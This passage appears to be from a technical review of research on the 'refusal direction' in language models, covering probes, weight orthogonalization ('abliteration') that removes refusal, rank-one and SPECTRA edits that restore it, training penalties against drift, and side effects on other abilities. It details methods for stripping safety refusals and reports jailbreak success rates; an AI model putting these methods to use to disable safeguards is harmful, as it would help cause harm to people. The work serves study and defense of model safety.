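Lee and colleagues tested this in three base models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 13B. They trained linear probes, which classify an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates, to separate 200 harmful prompts from 200 harmless ones. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The probes' AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944 on the base models and 0.946 to 0.976 on the matching chat models.

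A classifier based only on which words each prompt contained scored about 0.84, so vocabulary explains much of the separation in both base and aligned models. But every base model scored clearly higher than that, and alignment training added at most 0.043 to the score at any depth tested.

The distinction between harmful and harmless prompts also remained after harmful fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models almost never refused, but probes trained on the intact chat models still ranked prompts well in them, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.995 across six models. The cutoff between harmful and harmless often failed because the fine-tuning had shifted all the scores. A component that responds only above a fixed level could stop responding after such a shift, even though the information is still there.

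Jain and colleagues found no separate clusters of safe and unsafe prompts in the pretrained Llama 2 7B, which seems to contradict this. But their test compared each activation's distance from the two group averages, using all coordinates at once. If the groups differ slightly along one direction and vary widely along thousands of others, the difference hardly affects those distances, but a linear probe can still find it. Safety training may have enlarged a difference that was already present.

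### Detection before training, routing after

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, proposes a general account of this kind, in which a model first detects a concept, then uses a learned policy to route it to a type of response, and then generates that response. In this account, pretraining supplies most of the detection, and later training supplies the routing.

The evidence comes mainly from political censorship in nine open models, most of them Chinese. In the clearest case, Yi 1.5 9B, probes detected politically sensitive questions in the model's activations, but the model never refused one in English and rarely did in Chinese, so having this information in its activations was evidently not enough to make it refuse.

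Frank also shows that probes can easily mislead. With 48 prompts and thousands of coordinates, Frank's probes perfectly separated sensitive from neutral questions, but they did the same for food and technology, and even for randomly shuffled labels. Only tests on topics left out of the training data were informative, and accuracy on those was still 94% to 100%. Lee and colleagues also tested each base-model probe on prompts it had not seen, so this problem doesn't explain their result.

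For refusal, this would mean that safety training mainly changed the readers, the possibility raised in the first section. Their ΔW would then have r, or a direction close to it, among its leading input directions. Jain and colleagues' main result fits this, because the matrix they studied is a reader and its new response was specific to unsafe inputs. However, they found a similar response in the writer that follows it, so the changes were not confined to readers.

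On this account, removing a direction could also destroy knowledge from pretraining. When Frank weakened a political direction in Qwen3 8B, 39% of answers described the wrong event, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Doing the same with a safety direction produced no such substitutions. But those runs subtracted 2 to 20 times the activation's component along the direction, while directional ablation subtracts it once, so some of the errors may come from overcorrection.

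None of this evidence compares a model before and after safety training. The analogy between political censorship and refusal of harmful requests is plausible, but Frank found that the political and safety directions were nearly perpendicular in four of the five models compared.

### How chat formatting distorts the comparison

One way to see what safety training changed is to run the base and chat models on the same prompts and subtract their activations. Researchers usually give the chat model its prompts in a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends, and give the base model plain text. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) shows that the difference then also includes the effect of the formatting.

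Nakamura counted the singular components needed to account for 95% of the squared size of the differences. Giving both models the same template reduced this count by a factor of 3.9 in Llama 3.1 8B, 2.0 in Gemma 2 9B and 2.2 in Qwen 2.5 7B, leaving between 12 and 17 components. Lee and colleagues used a shared template when they compared base and chat models, so mismatched templates don't affect their AUROCs.

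Matching the template alone did not recover the refusal direction. The cosine between r and the leading direction of the differences stayed between 0.18 and 0.39. It rose only when Nakamura also subtracted the average difference on harmless prompts, reaching 0.77 in Llama, 0.86 in Gemma and 0.50 in Qwen.

Suppose, for example, that activations have two coordinates, and training moves them by (5, 1) on harmful prompts and by (5, 0) on harmless ones. The leading direction for the harmful prompts is about (0.98, 0.20), which mostly reflects the change common to all prompts. Subtracting (5, 0) from (5, 1) leaves (0, 1), the part specific to harmful prompts.

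The higher cosines look like evidence that training created r, but part of the agreement is built into the method. After both corrections, the average difference on harmful prompts is

d(chat) − d(base)

where each d is that model's difference in means. Since r is d(chat) scaled to length 1, the two will be similar unless the base model's own difference is large and points elsewhere. If d(chat) is (0, 5), the cosine is 1 when d(base) is zero, and it is also 1 when d(base) is (0, 2). In the first case training created the direction, and in the second it strengthened one that already existed.

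Nakamura also warns against judging importance by singular value. In Llama, ablating the leading direction of the template-matched differences reduced refusal from 97% to 84%, while ablating the second did not reduce it (99%). A small number of components is not a sign of safety training either. Chaudhury (2025), in *ALIGNMENT IS LOCALIZED*, copied four components of a middle layer's activations from a small Llama chat model into its base model and reproduced nearly the whole effect of preference tuning on a set of answer pairs. But Nakamura found that ordinary contrasts, such as English against French, also need only a few dozen components out of thousands.

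### What activations can't show about ΔW

Even a perfect measurement of the change in activations would not settle how much of ΔW lies along r. Suppose a writer receives the input t₀ before safety training and t afterwards, because earlier layers have changed too. Its output changes by

(W₀ + ΔW)t − W₀t₀ = ΔWt + W₀(t − t₀)

The first term comes from the change to this matrix, and the second from the old matrix receiving a new input. If training changed only the matrices that read from the residual stream, ΔW would be zero for every matrix that writes to it, but the second term could still shift the stream strongly along r.

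The ratio of 2.1 to 2.5 from Lee and colleagues is the only direct comparison between a weight difference and r in these studies, and it concerns fine-tuning that removes refusal. None of the studies reports what share of safety training's own ΔW lies along r, or the angle between r and that ΔW's leading output directions. Both calculations need only r and the weights from before and after training, and those weights are public for Llama 3.1 8B and for each stage of OLMo 2. But ΔW would include everything else the model learned at the same stage. To isolate safety training's contribution, researchers would have to train a second copy of the model on the same data without the safety examples and compare the two.

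## Can refusal be put back by writing the direction into the weights?

Weight orthogonalization removes the direction r from the weights to test whether refusal needs it. Some researchers have tried the opposite, writing r into the weights to see whether the model refuses more. It often does, but the result depends on which inputs make the edited weights output r.

### A constant needs a bias

Activation addition, like directional ablation, has an exact counterpart in the weights. Suppose a block writes Wt + b, where b is its output bias. Adding a vector c to the stream straight after the write gives

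x + Wt + b + c = x + Wt + (b + c)

so increasing the bias by c has the same effect, as *Why Steering Works* (2026) notes. Many current models have no output biases, and someone would have to add one.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out that changing the matrix W can't replace adding a constant to the output, because the effect of the change depends on the input t. A rank-one change aqᵀ, where a and q are column vectors, adds a(qᵀt) to the output. This term doubles when t doubles and is zero when t is perpendicular to q.

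A natural choice for the row is rᵀW, which gives

W′ = W + α r rᵀW

With α = −1, this is weight orthogonalization. A positive α amplifies what W writes along r, multiplying it by 1 + α. In the worked example from the second section, W wrote 0.6 along r for the input (1, 0), and α = 0.5 would raise this to 0.9. If W has already been orthogonalized, however, rᵀW is zero, so amplification at any strength changes nothing.

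### Rank-One Safety Injection

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, chose a different row. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection, changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream to

W′ = W + α s w̄ᵀ

Here s is the safety direction, which is, like r, a normalized difference in means, and w̄ is the average of W's rows. The push along s is α(w̄·t), so its size and sign depend on the input.

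The example matrix has rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so its average row is (2/3, 2/3). With s = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and α = 0.3, the push is 0.2 times the sum of the two inputs.

| Input t | Written along s before | Push | Written along s after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.8 |
| (3, 0) | 1.8 | +0.6 | 2.4 |
| (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| (−3, 2.5) | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the original matrix moved the stream slightly towards refusal, and the edit halves that movement.

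Multiplying out the formula shows that w̄·t is the average of the coordinates of the output Wt. For the input (1, 0), the output is (1, 0, 1), whose average is 2/3. This average has no obvious connection to harm. It also depends on the choice of coordinates, which have no special status in the stream. Abu Shairah and colleagues reason that an average input will produce a push towards refusal, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the push will be in that direction.

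The edit raised the refusal rate in all nine chat models tested, which had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. On 550 harmful requests, the increase ranged from 0.2 percentage points in Llama 2 7B, which already refused 99.8%, to 18.2 points in Yi 6B (from 81.3% to 99.5%). Llama Guard 3 scored the answers for safety, so some of those counted as refusals may be safe answers of another kind. Jailbreaks also succeeded less often. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the success rate against Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%.

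The edit's side effects were mostly small. The smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, complied with 91.4% of harmless instructions after the edit, down from 98.6%, and no other model's compliance fell by more than four points. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by at most 0.6 points.

Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose in every model, but possibly only because the models became more cautious. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) added a refusal vector to the activations of Llama 2 7B, and its TruthfulQA score rose from 45.3 to as much as 64.6. They read the answers and found that the model had become more conservative and more likely to refuse, which raises scores on the test.

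### Does the choice of direction matter?

Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited four Dolphin models, whose developers had fine-tuned them to ignore safety. To measure a usable direction, they had to give these models a system prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests. They removed the prompt before testing. The edit raised refusal in all four models, for example from 50.0% to 86.0% in one with 3 billion parameters. The choice of direction mattered a great deal, because refusal fell in three of the four models when they made the same kind of edit with a direction measured without the prompt.

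One of the edited Dolphin models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, refused 100% of the 550 requests, up from 65.8% before the edit. But attacks on HarmBench still succeeded 47.2% of the time, down from 54.7%, so the edit restored refusal less fully than the 100% figure suggests.

Another result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the direction matters. Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B have residual streams of the same width, so a direction from one can be written into the other. The 32B model's direction made the 14B model more resistant to jailbreaks than its own direction did. On the disguised requests, the jailbreak success rate fell from 81.2% to 34.5% with the borrowed direction and to 43.9% with the 14B model's own. Abu Shairah and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have learned a better representation of safety. But there is no reason to expect the coordinates of two separately trained models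 to match, so a borrowed direction should act like a random one unless the models share an origin.

Injecting random directions of the same strength would help settle this. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) ran such a control on activations rather than weights. In 13 selected cases where questioning had weakened a model's refusal, a shift along the refusal direction restored refusal in 11, and a random shift of equal size restored it in one.

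### Restoring refusal after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often weakens refusal even when the data is harmless. After Abu Shairah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions, its refusal rate fell from 99.8% to 82.7%. Injecting the refusal direction afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%. When they injected it before fine-tuning instead, the rate after fine-tuning was 98.6%. They conclude that a rank-one edit can't easily repair representations that fine-tuning has disrupted.

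The direction itself may also be part of the problem if it was measured on the fine-tuned model. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares refusal directions from before and after fine-tuning, using versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B that others had fine-tuned on medical, legal or financial data. After fine-tuning, the search for a refusal direction found its best candidate in a different layer, so the paper also compares layers.

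The table shows the percentage of adversarial suffixes that succeeded against the medical Llama 2 after a direction was amplified in a single layer. Without any edit, the rate was 31%.

| Direction | At the original model's layer | At the fine-tuned model's layer |
|---|---|---|
| From the original chat model | 20 | 4 |
| From the fine-tuned model | 27 | 25 |

The best combination was the old direction at the new layer, although they ran this comparison on only one model.

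To explain this result, Chhabra and colleagues measured how much that layer wrote along each direction on harmful prompts. Both amounts were about a quarter lower than before fine-tuning, almost entirely because changes to earlier layers had altered the layer's inputs. The injection can therefore restore refusal by making up for the weaker signal from those layers "rather than reverting a weight edit".

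Both directions had lost about the same amount, so the loss doesn't explain why the old one worked better. The difference was that the edit along the old direction was more selective. At the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, it responded much more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, while the edit along the new direction responded almost equally to both.

Their full method, SPECTRA, adds a filter to the amplification formula:

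W′ = W + α r₁ r₁ᵀΠW

Here r₁ is the original model's direction, and Π keeps only the output directions in which W is most active on harmful prompts. Where the matrix previously wrote h, it now writes h + α(r₁ᵀΠh)r₁. The filter Π is fairly mild, since it kept more than half of the 4,096 dimensions in the Llama models. After the edit, adversarial suffixes succeeded at most 1% of the time against the two Gemma models, down from 36% and 66%. Their success rate fell less against the legal and financial Llama models, from 66% to 43% and from 62% to 47%. Even before the edit, four of the five fine-tuned models refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, so these results mainly concern jailbreaks.

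### Holding the direction in place during fine-tuning

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the damage instead. They fine-tuned three chat models on reasoning problems and general dialogue, and remeasured the refusal direction at several checkpoints. It drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the data.

They then added a penalty to the training loss:

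loss = usual loss + λ Σ |rᵀx − rᵀx₀|

The direction r comes from the original model and stays fixed. The sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the training answers, x is the current activation, and x₀ is the activation before fine-tuning. The penalty discourages changes to these activations along r but not in other directions.

A large λ made the models safer but worse at the task they were learning. Because most of the drift happened early, Du and colleagues also tried applying a strong penalty for a few passes and then training normally. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, of six kinds of attack, judged by refusal phrases.

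| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mild penalty throughout | Strong penalty early | Strong penalty early, plus 1,000 safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 28.8 | 20.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 37.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 17.6 |

The safety examples alone reduced the rate in Llama 2 only to 35.3%, so they don't fully explain the results in the last column. Task accuracy stayed within about one point of ordinary fine-tuning in all of these runs.

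Du and colleagues take this as strong evidence that drift is one cause of lost refusal. The penalty reduced both drift and attack success, but in Llama 3 the mild version removed less than nine points of a 66-point increase, so drift along r is unlikely to be the whole cause there. Penalizing movement along a random direction would show how much of the benefit comes from slowing change in general. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar association for a harmfulness direction, which turned by 54.4° on average under harmful fine-tuning and by 20.4° with a training-time defense.

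### Why adding is not the mirror image of removing

Arditi and colleagues ablated r at every layer but needed to add it at only one. If r is removed at a single layer, later layers can write it back, whereas a vector added once stays in the residual stream unless something cancels it.

Rank-One Safety Injection seems to break this pattern, because refusal rose only modestly when Abu Shairah and colleagues edited just the layer where they had measured the direction, and it kept rising until they edited about 30% to 40% of the layers. But each edit adds only a small push, while activation addition adds the whole difference in means at once. SPECTRA edits a single layer and often works well, so the number of layers may matter less than the total push and the inputs that trigger it.

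Removal also has a natural stopping point, when the component along r reaches zero, but addition does not. Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the addition in Gemma 7B while also ablating a direction linked to false refusals. In one series, a strength of 0.4 reduced compliance with harmful requests from 73% to 32%, but a strength of 1 raised it to 84%. They measured compliance by counting refusal phrases, and at a strength of 1 the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts each word) had roughly doubled. The model was probably producing damaged text that contained no refusal phrases. Wang and colleagues consider ablation the more surgical operation.

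Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, found another asymmetry. They compared dense edits, which use a single refusal vector, with edits to features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They made all their edits to activations while the model ran.

The dense edit was clearly better for adding refusal to Gemma 2 9B. Both methods could reduce harmful compliance from 91% to 30%. At that level, the dense edit lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by about three points, and the sparse edit lowered it by about 19. With stronger edits, the sparse method reduced the score to nearly zero, while the dense method left it almost unchanged.

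When Luo and colleagues applied dense and sparse edits at the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, the dense edit was also more effective at removing refusal. Sparse edits had at first looked more efficient, changing behavior more for the same total disturbance to the activations, but that comparison spread the dense edit over all layers and applied the sparse one at a single layer. Luo and colleagues did not repeat the same-layer comparison on Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 27B, where the sparse advantage was larger, so it may disappear in those models too.

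### What false refusals reveal about the match

Putting refusal back is only useful if the model still answers harmless requests. Chhabra and colleagues gave 1,000 harmless instructions to each of their five fine-tuned models, before and after several kinds of edit. On average, false refusals rose by 94.0 percentage points with activation addition, 7.5 with Rank-One Safety Injection and 0.2 with SPECTRA. They tuned SPECTRA's strength for each model, so the comparison may favor it, but the ranking is what we would expect from the formulas. Activation addition uses a constant vector, which pushes harmless prompts towards refusal as hard as harmful ones. Rank-One Safety Injection scales its push by the average coordinate of an output, which varies between prompts for reasons unconnected with harm. SPECTRA amplifies a component that is already larger on harmful prompts, so it relies on earlier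 layers to tell the two apart. Lee and colleagues' probes showed that fine-tuned models often keep much of that distinction, so such a method can work after fine-tuning.

Safety training can learn this selectivity from its examples. In the simplified training step from the fourth section, the row of the weight change is the input t that the matrix received on a harmful prompt, so the change adds the most output for inputs similar to t. Rank-One Safety Injection uses a column along the refusal direction, as such a step might, but its row is unrelated to harmful prompts. It still makes models refuse more, which is good evidence that output along the direction promotes refusal, whichever weight change produces it. But edits with very different rows can raise refusal on harmful prompts by similar amounts, so the result is weak evidence that safety training made a similar change. Measuring false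 refusals is a stricter test, because they depend on the row as well as the column.

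## What else does the edit damage?

Weight orthogonalization deletes everything the model's components write along the refusal direction r, even if it is unrelated to refusal. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran standard tests on the 13 chat models they studied, before and after the edit. The table gives the changes in percentage points. ARC is a set of school science questions.

| Test | Average change | Lowest | Highest | Models that scored lower |
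|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.5 | −2.0 | +0.2 | 9 |
| ARC | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.7 | 9 |
| GSM8K | −0.8 | −6.3 | +1.5 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | −3.2 | −5.9 | −1.0 | 13 |

On the first three tests, most changes are too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception is Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU.

Arditi and colleagues chose r partly for its mild side effects, which helps to explain why the losses were small. They rejected any candidate whose ablation changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much.

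*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports a similar result for six newer models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On 1,000 MMLU questions, ablating the refusal direction changed the score by at most 0.7 points for five of them. The sixth, Qwen3 32B, lost 2.1 points, while ablating a random direction left its score almost unchanged.

### Why did TruthfulQA fall?

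Arditi and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA covers subjects close to those models refuse to discuss, such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies. If so, other ways of removing refusal should also lower the score, and adding refusal should raise it. Earlier work they cite did lower the score by fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, and the experiments in the previous section raised it by adding refusal. A general loss of knowledge would explain the drop less well, because MMLU scores barely changed.

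This supports a link between refusal and the TruthfulQA score, but it doesn't show what the edited models lost. A model would score lower if it became less cautious or worse at recognizing falsehoods. Comparing scores on the questions about sensitive subjects with scores on the rest of the test would help separate these explanations.

### One edit, several implementations

Applying the formula W′ = W − r rᵀW requires estimating r and deciding where and how strongly to edit. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared several public implementations at their default settings. One searched automatically for the best way to apply the edit, and two others made it in a single pass. The table shows GSM8K results for the three models that Young tested before and after editing.

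| Model | Score before (%) | Change with automatic search | Change with first single-pass edit | Change with second single-pass edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 44.58 | −4.47 | −0.99 | −0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.52 | −0.15 | −0.91 | −0.23 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 70.89 | −18.81 | +1.51 | −0.38 |

Both extremes come from the same model, Yi 1.5 9B. The standard error of a score was about 1.3 points, so the gain could be due to chance, but the loss is far too large to be. However, each figure comes from a single edit, and another run of the automatic search might have found a less damaging one.

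Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share some circuitry. The spread in Yi's scores is evidence against a strong version of this idea. If Yi could not lose refusal without losing mathematical ability, all three implementations should have lowered its score, and not all of them did. The large loss therefore seems to come from how one implementation carried out the edit.

This argument has a gap, because Young reports remaining refusal only for the automatic search. The single-pass edits may have done less damage because they removed less refusal. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare implementations that leave the same amount of refusal.

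The edit tended to remove refusal less successfully in the models it damaged more. Across eight models edited with the automatic search, those whose predictions on harmless prompts changed most also tended to be the ones that still refused the most after the edit (correlation 0.87).

### Zero is not a neutral value

Setting the component along r to zero leaves activations on harmless text unchanged only if they already have no component along r. They may have one, because r comes from the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, which determines how far apart the averages are but not where either lies.

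Suppose a stream has two coordinates, r = (1, 0), and activations average (2, 3) on harmless prompts and (6, 3) on harmful ones. Ablation moves both averages to (0, 3). It removes the 4 units that distinguish harmful prompts, but also the 2 units that harmless prompts normally have. If harmless activations usually lie between 1 and 3 along r, later layers now receive 0, a value they rarely or never received in training.

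Those 2 units may also carry information. If the component along r varies with, say, the formality of a text, ablation deletes that information too. Frank measured an overlap of about 7% between a direction chosen for ablation and directions linked to abilities such as mathematics, coding and writing, then removed the overlap before ablating.

Ablation also shortens activations. In the example, the harmless average shrinks from a length of 3.61 to 3. RMSNorm then divides by a smaller number, so the second coordinate, which ablation left unchanged, reaches the next block about 20% larger, as 1.41 instead of 1.18 (with γ set to 1). In general, if r accounts for a share s of an activation's squared length, the rest of the normalized activation grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − s). The effect is negligible for a typical direction in a stream with thousands of coordinates, but it can be large for a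 direction along which activations have a large component.

The edit also shortens the rows of the weight matrices. According to Young, some variants restore the original row lengths to limit the damage. This can partly undo the edit. In the worked example from the second section, the first two rows of W′ have lengths 0.8 and 0.6, down from 1. Restoring them gives (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). For the input (1, 0), the matrix then writes −0.16 along r instead of zero. The cause is the same as with output normalization, which also multiplies the coordinates of the output by unequal factors.

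### Keeping the harmless average

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that researchers should measure refusal from a reference point other than zero. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. If m is the mean activation on harmless prompts, their corrected ablation is

x′ = x − r(rᵀx) + r(rᵀm)

The last term adds back harmless prompts' average component along r. In the example, both averages now end up at (2, 3). A harmless activation of (2.5, 3) moves by 0.5, whereas ordinary ablation would move it by 2.5.

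The clearest case for the correction is a recurrent model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5. When Marshall and colleagues ablated its refusal direction, the model produced a string of digits and word fragments. With the correction, it wrote coherent text. They inspected its activations and concluded that plain ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2. Both versions of the edit erase the differences between prompts along r, so this example shows that the harm can come from setting the component along r to zero. But it is only one example, from an unusual architecture, and the transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested mostly still worked after zeroing.

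Weight orthogonalization alone cannot put the harmless average back, since adding a constant requires a bias.

### Centered ablation

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, worked out exactly how ablation affects harmless text in one special case, where the only edit comes after the last block. Nothing follows except the final normalization and the unembedding. If oₖ is token k's score before the edit, its score afterwards is proportional to

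oₖ − √n · cos(x, r) · fₖ

Here n is the number of coordinates, and fₖ is the score that token k gets when r, multiplied by the γ factors, is passed through the unembedding. The factor of proportionality is positive and the same for all tokens, so it doesn't change which token scores highest. Ablation therefore always shifts the scores in the same pattern, and the cosine between the activation and r determines the size of the shift. The edit leaves an activation unchanged only if this cosine is zero.

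Activations on harmless text often have a nonzero component along the refusal direction r, because activations at the last layer cluster around a shared direction, far from zero. If r overlaps with that shared direction, removing r affects nearly all text. In Gemma 2 9B, removing r turned half of the answers to harmful requests into repetition.

Dang and Ngo correct the direction instead of adding a constant. They subtract from r its component along the harmless average and rescale the result to length 1. In the two-coordinate example, this gives about (0.83, −0.55), which is perpendicular to (2, 3). Ablating it leaves the harmless average unchanged and moves the harmful average from (6, 3) to about (3.23, 4.85), which is 1.6 times the harmless average. Normalization removes this difference in length, so the unembedding receives the same input for both averages.

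Dang and Ngo tested the method on eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the share of answers that collapsed into repetition fell from 50% to 1%. They also measured how many answers to harmless prompts the edit rewrote, counting an answer as rewritten if it was less than 50% similar to the original. In the four models where r overlapped most with the harmless average, the share of rewritten answers was 12 to 40 percentage points lower with centered ablation than with ordinary ablation. In the other four, the difference was at most 5 points. The overlap is therefore a good predictor of how much harmless text the edit changes.

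At this layer, adding a constant, as Marshall and colleagues do, changed more harmless answers than centered ablation did, by 39 to 46 percentage points in the three models with the greatest overlap. Adding a constant keeps the original r, so it still erases natural variation along the shared direction. But Marshall and colleagues apply their correction in a middle layer, where the results might differ. The exact formula also doesn't apply to weight orthogonalization, because changes in earlier layers pass through attention and the MLPs before they reach the output.

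### What the usual checks miss

In the same experiments, MMLU scores shifted by at most 0.7 points, even where ablation changed up to 88% of the harmless answers. A multiple-choice score depends only on which of four letters gets the highest probability, and that can stay the same while most of a model's prose changes. The 88% counts all changed answers, not all of which were worse. A judge model comparing them with the originals showed no strong preference in 23 of 24 combinations of model and method.

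Another common check compares the original and edited models' predictions for the first token of an answer to harmless prompts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is a token's probability before the edit and q is its probability afterwards. It is zero if the predictions are identical.

In his 2026 comparison of older and newer releases, Young accepted only edits that kept this divergence below a fixed limit. He then tested the edited models on knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and coding. Across the 42 models in the main comparison, the average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. First-token divergence was essentially uncorrelated with these changes (−0.03, over a larger set of 56 edited models). Divergence computed over whole answers had a stronger correlation (−0.48).

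The largest losses came from edits that Young had corrected for the leak through output normalization. These edits met the same first-token limit, but the average score fell by 21.4 points in Gemma 4 31B and by 8.1 points in OLMo 2 32B. On one coding test, Gemma's score fell by 53 points.

An edit that has little effect on the first token can still have a large effect later in the answer. If an edit gives each token a 1% chance of changing, the first token stays the same 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer stays the same only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). In a calculation or a program, one wrong token can spoil everything after it.

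Damage can also distort measurements of refusal. Dang and Ngo gave 120 collapsed answers from Gemma 2 9B to two standard judges. The HarmBench classifier rated 1.7% of them harmful, which would have made the broken model look safe. Llama Guard 3 rated 98.3% harmful, so the edit would have looked like a complete success.

### Changes in other behavior

Many users would welcome one side effect of the edit. In Young's 2026 comparison, 41 of the 42 edited models refused harmless prompts significantly less often than before.

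Removing the refusal direction can also change what a model reports about its own internal states. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The unedited model said yes in 10.8% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. After the refusal direction was ablated, it said yes in 63.8% of trials with an injection and 7.3% of trials without one. It also named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%.

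The researchers' explanation is that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, and that this denial relies partly on the same mechanism as refusal. Two further experiments support this explanation. Fine-tuning models to affirm that they have internal states also improved detection, while ablating a random direction mostly did not. The effect appeared in four other models, though its size varied a lot and was negligible on average in Olmo 3.1 32B at the same injection strength. The edited Gemma became incoherent when the researchers injected concepts more strongly, so the edit also made it more fragile.

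Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, looked for side effects on a task that involves no refusal. Two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B, predicted each week whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall. The original and edited versions received identical information and made 21,600 predictions in total. The edited Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both edited models also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when asked to criticize their own decisions.

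After the edit, stated confidence fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the edit simply removed inhibition, we would expect confidence to rise in both.

Fafuła used edited models that someone else had published, and did not test models edited along a random direction. The results therefore show that these edited models decide differently, but do not show that the refusal direction itself carries optimism or doubt. Small technical differences can also produce such effects. Fafuła discarded a first set of results for the edited Gemma because an outdated chat template in its files had garbled the instructions.

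### Compliance is not competence

An edited model that agrees to a request may still be unable to carry it out. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) found that removing refusal made code models attempt a task they had refused, but their success still depended on their size. Young cites a similar result, in which projecting out one vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised a score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50.

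This is expected, since the edit only removes something from the model. It can expose an ability that refusal was hiding, as the introspection results suggest, but it does not teach the model anything. A fall in the refusal rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much more harm a model could help cause. The gap between the two is likely to narrow as models become more capable.

### Does selective damage mean separate storage?

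Even if an edit removed refusal and nothing else, that would not show that training had stored refusal in its own part of the network. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and an MLP neuron's column in the output matrix is (0.6, 0.8, 1). When active, the neuron writes one unit along r and one unit along the third coordinate, which some unrelated ability relies on. The edit changes the column to (0, 0, 1), which removes the refusal signal and leaves the other signal intact, although both came from the same neuron.

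If the edit removes refusal but leaves the other tested abilities mostly intact, that is evidence that refusal and those abilities use different directions in the residual stream, but not that they use different weights. The evidence about directions is weaker when researchers chose the refusal direction r because removing it had mild side effects.

Damage to other abilities does not prove shared storage either. In the two-coordinate example, ablation displaced harmless activations only because their average along r was 2 instead of 0. That shift could impair the model's mathematics even if the model used nothing along r to do mathematics. A loss would be better evidence of sharing if it persisted when the component along r was held at its average for harmless activations, and if it exceeded the loss from removing an equally large component along other directions. Random directions are a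 weak control because activations usually have much smaller components along them than along r.

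## Why does refusal that varies across directions survive the edit?

Weight orthogonalization deletes one direction, so developers could defend a model by training it to refuse without relying on any single direction. Several teams have trained models that still refuse most harmful requests after this edit. They often say their training spreads refusal more widely over the model's internal space, but few measured whether it does.

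### When does spreading help?

Suppose refusal uses two perpendicular directions, e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), and harmless prompts give (0, 0). If every harmful prompt activates both directions equally, giving (1, 1), the difference in means is also (1, 1), and normalizing it gives r ≈ (0.71, 0.71). Removing the component along r then leaves (0, 0), so editing out one direction removes both components because they always occur together in equal amounts.

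Now suppose half the harmful prompts give (1, 0) and the other half give (0, 1). The difference in means is (0.5, 0.5), so r is the same as before but now points between the two directions. Removing r from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), and removing it from (0, 1) leaves (−0.5, 0.5), so half of each prompt's original component survives. With k directions, each produced by an equal share of the prompts, a fraction 1 − 1/k survives, which is 90% for ten directions.

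Much less of the refusal component survives the edit on average when the split is uneven. If 90% of harmful prompts give (1, 0) and 10% give (0, 1), the larger group keeps about 1% of its component, while the smaller group keeps about 99%.

Removing any single direction eliminates at most 1/(stable rank) of the total squared length of the refusal residuals, which are the harmful activations minus the harmless average. The even split has a stable rank of 2, so at least half of the squared length survives, while the uneven split has a stable rank of 1.11, so as little as a tenth may survive.

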